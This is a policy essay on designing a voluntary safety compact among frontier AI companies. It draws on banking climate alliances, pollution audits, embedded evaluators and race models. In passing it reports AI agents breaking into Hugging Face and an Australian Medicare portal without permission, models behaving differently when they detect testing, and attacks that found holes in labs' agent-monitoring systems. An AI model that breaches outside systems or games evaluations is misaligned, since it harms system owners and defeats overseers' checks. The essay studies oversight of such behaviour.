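The compromise did not last. Six of the largest American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, left between late December 2024 and early January 2025, and Canada's six largest followed before the end of January, according to ESG Dive (2025). By April the alliance had 128 banks with $47 trillion in assets, according to ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C*. Its membership had fallen by about a tenth and its members' total assets by more than a third.

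That month the remaining banks voted to loosen the rules. The old guidelines stated that banks "shall" set a 2050 target consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, or explain why they had not. The new ones stated that banks "should" set a target in line with the broader goals of the Paris Agreement. About 80 percent of members voted, 90 percent of them in favour, according to the Washington Examiner's *Green banking group softens rules in bid to stem Wall Street exodus*. Triodos, a Dutch bank, announced its departure the same day, according to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left over the summer. On 3 October 2025 the alliance announced that its members had voted to close it.

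### Political pressure and weak rules

Political and legal pressure probably explains most of the departures. Republican politicians had warned banks that belonging to climate alliances might be illegal and could cost them business with state governments. Some lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). The American banks left between Trump's election and his inauguration, although the alliance had not suddenly tightened its rules. ESG Dive reported that some of them then avoided investigations by state attorneys general.

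The banks' later behavior also fits this explanation. According to Trellis' *With the NZBA in limbo, banks risk zombie net zero targets*, all the banks that left except Wells Fargo appeared to be keeping their own net-zero pledges. They seem to have wanted to leave the alliance more than they wanted to drop the targets. In terms of club theory, v had turned negative for them, so lowering c could not bring them back. That would also explain why more large banks left after the alliance had loosened its rules.

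The rules let a bank leave within a week and owe nothing afterwards. A longer notice period would have slowed the departures, but probably no private rule could have stopped a bank that feared prosecution from leaving.

The promises also had little visible effect while banks were still members. Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, studied European lending records and found that banks with net-zero commitments did not cut credit to the sectors they had targeted. The banks' borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce their emissions, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects. An earlier version of the study found that the largest banks, and those with the most exposure to polluting industries, were the most likely to make commitments, much as large polluters belonged to Responsible Care. Many of the banks' targets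 were for 2030 or later, so some effect might still have come, but politics can't explain why lending hadn't changed while the alliance was still growing.

### Who should belong to an AI compact

An AI compact needs an entry test that covers companies whose models could cause severe harm but doesn't burden every software firm. The test could be based on what a company's models can do, how much computing power the company used to train them, or how much it spends.

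| Entry test | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability on agreed tests | Closest to the danger itself | Known only after training, and a company could test its model half-heartedly |
| Computing power used in training | Measurable, and partly known in advance | Better methods give the same capability for less computing |
| Spending on AI development | Appears in company accounts | Misses cheap copies of strong models |

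A fixed computing threshold goes out of date quickly. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only a quarter as many in two years, well below a threshold of 10²⁶. The compact would also have to specify whether further training after the main run counts toward the threshold. It would probably be best to cover any company that exceeds a threshold for either computing power or spending, and then use capability tests to decide how many duties it has. A company that spends heavily on harmless models would have to have them tested but would have few other duties.

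Developers of openly released models need different duties. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them, so the company can't withdraw the model or monitor how people use it. A compact that relied on monitoring after release would either exclude these developers or bind them to rules they couldn't follow. Testing before release applies to them too, and arguably matters more because they can't undo a mistake. The Standards Authority's first evaluations would probably leave out many of them, so their models would go unchecked. Excluding them also carries a legal risk. Pitofsky warned in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* that courts won't accept self-regulation designed to shut out innovative rivals.

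Chinese companies pose a harder problem. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, so joint promises are possible, but those commitments mainly required companies to publish a policy. A Chinese company might be unwilling, or legally unable, to give an unreleased model to testers who work closely with the American government, and American companies would have the same difficulty with testers close to the Chinese government. Separate national compacts could use the same tests and accept each other's results. Responsible Care spread abroad in roughly this way, through national associations, but in many countries chemical companies could belong to the association without adopting the programme, according to a case study in *Voluntary Codes*. If an AI compact let national branches use its name without requiring their members to adopt its rules, the weakest branch could damage the reputation of the others.

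New companies should be able to join as soon as they pass the entry test, and existing members shouldn't be able to change the terms to keep them out. A newcomer needs some time to hire testers and write procedures, but the banking alliance's 18 months would be too long, because an AI company could release several models in that time. It would be safer to require an outside audit before a company can advertise its membership, and to apply the testing rules to its next model.

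If members could leave with a week's notice, a company whose model failed a test on 1 March could resign that day and release the model on 8 March without breaking any rule. The compact could prevent this by continuing to apply its duties to any model whose training began while the company was a member. Companies would have to agree to this by contract when they joined, since a former member has no other reason to comply.

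### When one large company stays out

The earlier example of five equal companies gives a rough idea of the damage. Without a compact, each company loses 30. If four companies join and test, each loses 10 to its own test and 6 to the harm the outsider causes, for a total of 16, while the outsider loses only 6.

Each of the four members is still 14 better off than without a compact. But the outsider also releases its models sooner and may take customers from them. If each member loses more than 14 this way, all four would do better to abandon the compact. The effect on safety is worse if the outsider has the most capable models, because it then adds more danger than the equal share assigned to it in this example.

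The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, the asset managers' counterpart to the banking alliance, suggests how quickly one departure can matter. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its activities shortly afterwards. In October it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). Other members faced the same political pressure, so BlackRock's departure may have been as much a symptom of that pressure as a cause of the initiative's changes.

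### Minimum-participation clauses

Under a minimum-participation clause, members' duties start only once enough rivals have joined. A company can then sign early without the risk of being the only one to slow down. If the duties also lapse whenever membership falls below the minimum, the clause discourages companies from leaving. Suppose the minimum is four and four of the five companies have joined. A member that leaves ends the compact and raises its own loss from 16 to 30.

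With a minimum of four members, the fifth company loses 6 if it stays out and 10 if it joins, so each of the five may delay signing in the hope of being the one left out. A minimum of five removes this incentive, because either everyone joins and loses 10 or nobody joins and everyone loses 30. But it gives every company a veto. If one company is about to overtake its rivals and would lose 35 from a delay, it will refuse to join, and the other four will lose 30 each when they could have lost only 16.

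A few countries can hold up a treaty that needs certain ratifications before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries, and three decades later it is still not in force. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases set a threshold instead of naming countries. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005 even though the United States had refused to ratify it, but only after Russia ratified, because by then the 55 percent could not be reached without Russia's emissions.

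For AI, a minimum share of the computing power used to train frontier models would probably be a better condition for starting the commitments than a list of companies that must join. With a minimum of 70 percent, any company that controls more than 30 percent could still block the start, so the drafters would need to know the shares before choosing the number. They could apply this condition only to duties that put a company at a disadvantage, such as delaying a release. Reporting serious incidents is much less burdensome and is useful even among two or three companies, so that duty could start on the day they sign.

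## Information: what must be disclosed and who checks it

Every other rule in a compact depends on its information rules, because nobody can fine a company for skipping a test without knowing that it did. Two companies could start reporting serious incidents on the day they sign, but only if they have agreed on what counts as serious, who should be told and how soon.

### One claim, from internal estimate to public statement

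AI companies use their own models for research, including research on the next models. If that speeds up development enough, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has built safeguards against them. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic also gave a private version of the report to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

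"Not yet by a factor of 2" is accurate for an estimate of 1.97, but would be equally accurate for 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3 and no known bias, for example, there would be a 46 percent chance that the true factor was above 2, which few readers would have guessed from the public sentence.

The claim also reached the public late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, when it had already evaluated a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

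According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its research speed would help its rivals do the same. But without that evidence, readers have to trust METR for conclusions they can't check.

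All of these changes happened after Anthropic wrote down its estimate. A claim can also change earlier, when a team picks which indicator to track or leaves an odd result out of its internal write-up. An outside reader of the final report would be unlikely to notice. Outside review can still improve the final report. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, and expected the company to revise the public version.

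### Four channels

A safety finding can go to the public, to an outside evaluator, to rival companies or to a government. These audiences can use it in different ways, so a compact needs separate disclosure rules for each.

Customers, investors and journalists can put pressure on a company, but anything they can read also reaches rivals and criminals. An outside evaluator can examine raw evidence and keep it secret, but can't stop a release. Rivals most need to hear about failures that their own models might share, and least need to hear how a company trains its models. A government can keep secrets, but it can also act on what it learns, so a company may be reluctant to volunteer bad news.

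The same finding may need a different version for each channel. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results, according to METR's list of updates. Each company needs every detail to fix the faults. Other developers need to know what kind of weakness to look for, and the public needs to know that the weaknesses existed and whether the company has fixed them. Publishing the full details before they are fixed would mostly help attackers.

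For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was given access to four companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. It wrote a private report for each company, then a single public report after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, so a company can't avoid scrutiny by keeping its strongest model unreleased. But companies can still refuse to take part, or withhold approval for the details that matter most.

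Governments face a similar problem when they have no power to demand access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, depends on companies' goodwill for access to them. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given the institute such access. Anthropic gave it pre-release access to a model released that June. An institute that depends on goodwill has to consider whether publishing a harsh finding will lead a company to delay or withhold its next model. It could avoid this problem if the compact fixed the date and extent of access in advance.

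### A certificate three weeks before a fire

Access helps little if inspectors miss or ignore problems. On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. Locked exits and barred windows trapped many of them. About three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a workplace standard that covers health and safety, based on a local subcontractor's inspections. The New York Times reported the certification within days of the fire.

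A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson. Inspectors could not have been expected to predict arson, but locked exits trap people whatever starts the fire, and they are among the first things a safety inspection should find. The people who worked there every day must have known the exits were locked, but the system relied on a few visits by inspectors, and foreign buyers saw only the certificate.

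Factories choose and pay their own certifiers under SA8000, so a certifier known for failing factories may lose business. But one disaster isn't enough to show that the payment led to a faulty certificate. The factory could also have been certified because the inspector was incompetent or because it unlocked its doors for the visit.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) directly tested the effect of an auditor's incentives. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's pollution and reports to both the plant and the state regulator.

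The rules already barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. In an earlier draft of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) estimated that a thorough audit cost about 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common type in the sample. Plants paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back their audit work or stopped auditing.

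The researchers worked with the regulator and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to a new system with four parts:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. **Payment.** The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
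3. **Back-checks.** An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a back-check was 20 percent.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

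Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reporting improved further when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that this part had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise that change. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

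### Which parts carry over to AI

Central payment is the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Members would pay the compact's office, which would pay evaluators a fee that doesn't depend on what they find. Random assignment is harder because few organisations have the skill and security to examine an unreleased frontier model. If only four qualify, a company can guess which ones it might get. Random assignment would still prevent the company from replacing an evaluator it disliked, which was probably much of its value in Gujarat.

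Back-checks could in one respect work better for AI than they did for pollution. A company can save an exact copy of a model, so a second team can repeat the same test on the same model, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so both teams could get the same misleading result.

The checking rate would have to be higher for AI evaluators because they make fewer assessments. Suppose an auditor files false reports on 15 plants, the most a Gujarat team could take on, and each report has an independent 20 percent chance of a back-check. The chance of at least one check is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96 percent. For an AI evaluator that makes two assessments a year, the chance would be only 36 percent. With so few assessments, the compact's office could check most of them.

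Paying evaluators for accuracy suits test scores, which another team can reproduce. It suits judgements such as "catastrophic risk is low" much less well, because we may never learn whether they were right. Evaluators paid to match a second evaluator might just report what they expect the second to say.

The most important difference is that Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. The researchers think plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. In an AI compact with no penalties, the same four reforms could make the reports honest without changing the companies' conduct.

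### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests could not have caught this incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

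Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on 12 September. Both companies worried about trade secrets, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that they had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. However, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees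 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo is to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to review OpenAI's own tests of model alignment. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is to help monitor and debug training.

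| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad, employee-like access for six staff | An agreed subject for each assessor, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Choice of assessor | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four and must approve each member of Transluce's team |
| Payment | None, though METR receives access and computing | None for METR or Transluce, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
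| Redaction | Anthropic may require it for non-public information | OpenAI may ask for it, but under Apollo's terms not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Delay | No right to delay reported | OpenAI sees Transluce's report before release, and may ask assessors to delay publication |
| Right to publish | Yes, including whether redactions affected the findings | Yes, with limits on internal models and on what staff say |

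OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes the programme doesn't meet Altman's September promise. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reached a similar view. The programme may well satisfy the White House Accord, which doesn't specify how much access an auditor gets.

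The limit on internal models is probably the most damaging. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but isn't allowed to publish any results about it. If the worst problems appear long before release, as Apollo argues, the public will get results only about the models where those problems are least likely to begin. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will see them. A compact could keep the restriction but let it expire, for instance 90 days after the assessment.

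Both companies made a useful concession by letting evaluators describe the limits on their work. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affected its conclusions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to the pilot. Evaluators can describe these limits without revealing trade secrets, but readers still can't judge whether the limits were justified. METR's readers, for example, know that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence but not whether it had to remove so much. A compact could let a second cleared evaluator read the redacted passages and state whether each one contained a genuine secret.

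Neither company's arrangement closely resembles the Gujarat reforms. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. METR also recently raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources, so it can afford to lose a client. But the companies chose the evaluators, and nobody rechecks the findings. An evaluator whose reports annoy a company could also lose its access, which it can't get elsewhere.

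Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent at all, partly because its access depends on Anthropic's consent. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors would probably have to withdraw over some ties of this kind. However, METR has since told the public that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold and that the company redacted most of the key evidence. An evaluator intent on pleasing Anthropic would be unlikely to have written either. This is encouraging, but both statements come from the first months of the arrangement, when many people were watching.

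Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may do more for safety than another public report, but a compact shouldn't count it as an outside check.

### Reporting an incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A promise to report serious incidents promptly might not have prevented the delay. A workable rule has to specify four things, and the deadlines below are only examples.

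| Part of the rule | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident | A model enters an outside system without the owner's permission, whatever the harm |
| Clock | Promptly | First notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, details within 7 days, full report within 60 days |
| Recipient | The relevant authorities | The system's owner, the government of the country concerned and the compact's office |
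| Content | Appropriate information | Which system and model, what data the model reached, what the company has done and what it doesn't yet know |

The trigger for reporting should depend on what the model did, not on how much damage it caused. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident itself "completely unacceptable". Under a rule that covered only serious harm, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. But a trigger can be too sensitive. Agents may run into thousands of blocked pages and failed logins a day, and a separate notice for each would make the important ones hard to find. Members could report successful entries within 24 hours and send a monthly count of blocked attempts.

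A company can report a breach three months late because it keeps quiet or because it doesn't notice the breach. A deadline that starts when the company suspects a breach addresses the first problem but may worsen the second, since the deadline never starts if the company doesn't look. The compact would therefore also need to require companies to search the records of agents' activity at set intervals. With a weekly search and a 24-hour deadline, the government should learn of a breach that shows up in the records within about eight days.

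It matters who receives a disclosure because the victim may be in another country. If OpenAI had told only an American office about the Medicare breach, Australian officials could not have checked their portal or warned patients. Other AI companies need a separate notice that describes the type of failure but not how the agent got in. They could then check their own agents within days, while the portal's owner repairs the weakness.

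The company should send the first notice even if it is incomplete. Investigators usually want to understand a breach before they describe it, and lawyers want to know who is liable. Letting the company answer "we don't yet know" in the first 24 hours removes the best excuse for waiting. Some disclosure laws now set reporting duties too, and a compact's deadlines should be at least as strict as theirs.

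### Staff who report a breach

Employees often know about things that evaluators don't know to ask about, such as a test that a team quietly dropped. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report illegal conduct, but breaking a voluntary commitment is usually not illegal, so an employee who reveals it may have no protection.

Employees can face considerable pressure to stay silent. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the report. The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to end such agreements, give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert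 body, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

A compact could use its members' contracts to give staff the right to report a suspected breach of the compact directly to its office, even if the breach is legal. Members would promise not to punish staff who report and would cancel any agreement that forbids such reports. The office would also have to protect the identities of those who report carefully, because in a team of five the details of a complaint can reveal who made it.

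Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI if Apollo misunderstands a casual remark, but it also means that Apollo may need OpenAI's confirmation to publish an employee's account of a test the company dropped. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers can at least learn that information is missing.

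### Candour and publicity

A duty to publish bad news can discourage a company from looking for it. Suppose a voluntary test costs a company 1 and has a 20 percent chance of revealing a fault. Finding the fault early saves the company 20, but publicity about it costs 25. The test is worth 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 to the company if the result stays private, but 0.2 × (20 − 25) − 1 = −2 if the company must publish it. The company therefore runs the test only if it can keep the result private.

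METR raised the same concern in a 2025 note on what companies should disclose. According to PulseAugur's summary, the note proposes sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. People tend to admit more to a small group of experts than to the press. American nuclear plant operators similarly keep the grades they give one another confidential.

Confidential reporting makes people safer only if the recipient has the power and the motive to act. A frank confidential report that stayed with the factory's owners would not have helped the workers in Karachi.

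The compact can reduce the conflict by making the most important tests compulsory. A company then can't avoid bad results by not testing, and disclosing that it ran the tests reveals no secret. Results above an agreed threshold would go to the evaluator and the compact's office at once, and to the public after the company has had a set time to fix the fault. Results of voluntary tests could stay private unless they reveal an immediate danger, so that a company that tests more thoroughly than its rivals doesn't look worse for it.

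## Payoffs: making a breach cost more than it gains

A company that skips a required test may gain more than it loses, even if everyone finds out. The payoff rules in an AI compact determine whether this happens, and a short calculation shows roughly how large the penalty must be.

### When breaking a promise pays

The earlier condition for keeping a compact assumed that a breach always ends it. With imperfect detection and an immediate penalty, a company that cares only about money keeps its promise if

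G ≤ p(F + δL / (1 − δ))

G is what the company gains from the breach, p is the chance that others detect it, and F is the immediate penalty. L is the membership benefit that a detected company loses in each later period. Delta (δ) is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the company gives to the next period relative to the present one. Losing L in the next period counts as losing δL today, and losing it again in the period after that counts as δ²L. If the losses continue forever, they total δL / (1 − δ).

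Suppose a company would gain $2 billion by skipping a test and releasing its model early, and the other members have a 50 percent chance of finding out. As with current pledges, the immediate penalty is near zero. But if they catch the company, it loses benefits worth $300 million a year, such as cheaper insurance and customers who prefer members.

| | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership benefits lost after detection | $5.7 billion | $1.2 billion |
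| Expected loss at a 50 percent chance of detection | $2.85 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Gain from the breach | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| More profitable choice | Comply | Breach |

The company breaches when its discount factor, δ, falls below about 0.93. Ordinary discounting might put δ at 0.95. If the company also thinks there is a 16 percent chance each year that the race will end, perhaps because one developer wins decisively, δ falls to 0.95 × 0.84, or about 0.8. Losing its reputation is a weak penalty in such a race because the company may not need that reputation once the race ends.

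The immediate penalty doesn't depend on δ. At δ = 0.8, a penalty of $2.8 billion would make compliance worthwhile again. If the chance of detection rose from 50 to 90 percent, about $1 billion would be enough, so spending on evaluators can replace a large part of the penalty. Drafters will rarely know these numbers well, and G changes with every model. A penalty set as a share of the model's revenue would at least grow with the gain.

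### A race model with voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing towards a large prize. In each round, a team works safely or unsafely. Safe work has a cost and moves the team forward at speed 1. Unsafe work is free and moves it at a higher speed, s. The teams also share a small market income each round in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish takes the prize, and they split it if they finish together. A team that has worked unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

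In the main example s is 1.5, the prize is 10,000 and a safe team needs 100 rounds. If an always-unsafe team has a 60 percent risk of disaster, the average payoffs per round are roughly these:

| A team's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Each team earns more by working unsafely, whatever its rival does. But when both work unsafely, each earns 31 instead of the 51 it would have earned if both had worked safely.

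This conflict arises only at intermediate levels of risk. Let r be the risk of disaster, and ignore the small income from each round. Two unsafe teams then earn (1 − r)s times as much as two safe teams, so the pair does better with safety if r is above 1 − 1/s. But a single team whose rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe does better with safety only if r is above 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, these thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, the pair does better with safety, but each team has an incentive to work unsafely.

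Han and colleagues then let the teams make a binding agreement before the race to work safely. A team could refuse and work unsafely without penalty, but a team that agreed and then cheated could have its speed cut. In one version the other team imposed the cut and lost some speed itself, and in another an outside institution imposed it. The researchers simulated a population of teams that tended to copy the strategies that earned most. The strategies included openly refusing the agreement, agreeing and then cheating, keeping the agreement without punishing cheats, and keeping it while punishing them.

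In the lower part of the conflict range, teams that kept agreements and punished cheats came to dominate. They also worked unsafely against rivals that refused to commit, so refusing gave those rivals no advantage over them. At higher risks, most teams worked safely even without an agreement. Adding commitments to punishment reduced unsafe work most when punishers lost a lot by punishing. When punishment was inefficient, some cheats survived. Punishment by the institution produced similar results to punishment by rivals.

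These results depend on generous assumptions. The most important is that a team always sees what its rival did in the previous round, so p is 1, whereas an AI company can skip a test without rivals knowing. The punishment is also severe, since in the main example it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe team. No member of an AI compact can do that to another. Finally, a disaster in the model hurts only the team that took the risk. Han and colleagues therefore treat unsafe work as the better collective outcome when the risk is below 0.33, but counting harm to outsiders would lower that boundary.

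### Detection delays and the gain from speed

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and studies two companies that can each stop development permanently. If the companies learn of a stop too slowly, or have too little trust that the other is rational, neither gains by stopping first, and both may race until disaster. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each company loses little by waiting for the other to stop.

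The later model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) fits a compact better because companies can slow down and speed up again. Two companies can pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety research does, and each sees the other's progress only after a delay. An agreement to pace fails if the risk of disaster is low, and holds whatever the delay if the risk is high enough. At risks in between, it holds only if the delay is short enough.

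A cheating company builds up its lead during the delay before it is detected. If safety research advances at half a company's top speed, a company that races in secret for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Its rival can then race too, but can't undo the lead. Fudenberg and Koh point out that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a related result for agreements between countries, where growing computing power shrinks the time left to respond to a secret advance.

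Companies would still gain from moving fast even if every missed audit were detected. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a race model to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In the main scenario, three companies each put half their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A limit on research that binds all three lowers it to 6 percent. If only one company slows down by the same amount, the chance falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction.

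Gan also considers a case in which audits lead the companies to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent. The companies respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. These figures depend on assumed inputs, including the 75 percent, so they are not forecasts. The offsetting response is still a good reason to penalize early releases as well as missed audits.

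People playing a race game for money also reacted to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of ending the race, equivalent to a δ of 0.8. The maximum risk that a winner would lose heavily because of unsafe choices was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

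Participants chose unsafe development about as often at 60 percent as at 90 percent. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. The researchers had not planned this second analysis, and individuals in a game are a poor model for how companies behave. But if the pattern holds, doubling an already large penalty may achieve less than giving members prompt evidence that their rivals are complying.

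### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear power companies built a system of peer pressure that has lasted more than four decades. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government rules. That December, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

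The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil drilling. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other power companies for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and review. INPO matched industry pay, and its members covered its budget of about $99 million in proportion to how many reactors they owned.

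INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent received a 1, and only 10 to 15 percent received a 3 or 4. INPO kept the grades from the public. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

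The executives had to attend this meeting. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that the industry knew "we sink or swim together". An accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against the whole industry. The executives knew enough to notice a weak excuse, and could lend staff to a struggling plant.

Insurance added financial pressure. Plant owners insured their own sites against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that they owned. NEIL could see INPO's ratings and charged less to insure plants with better ratings. An owner that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and would have risked losing its insurance. No owner had tried this by 2011.

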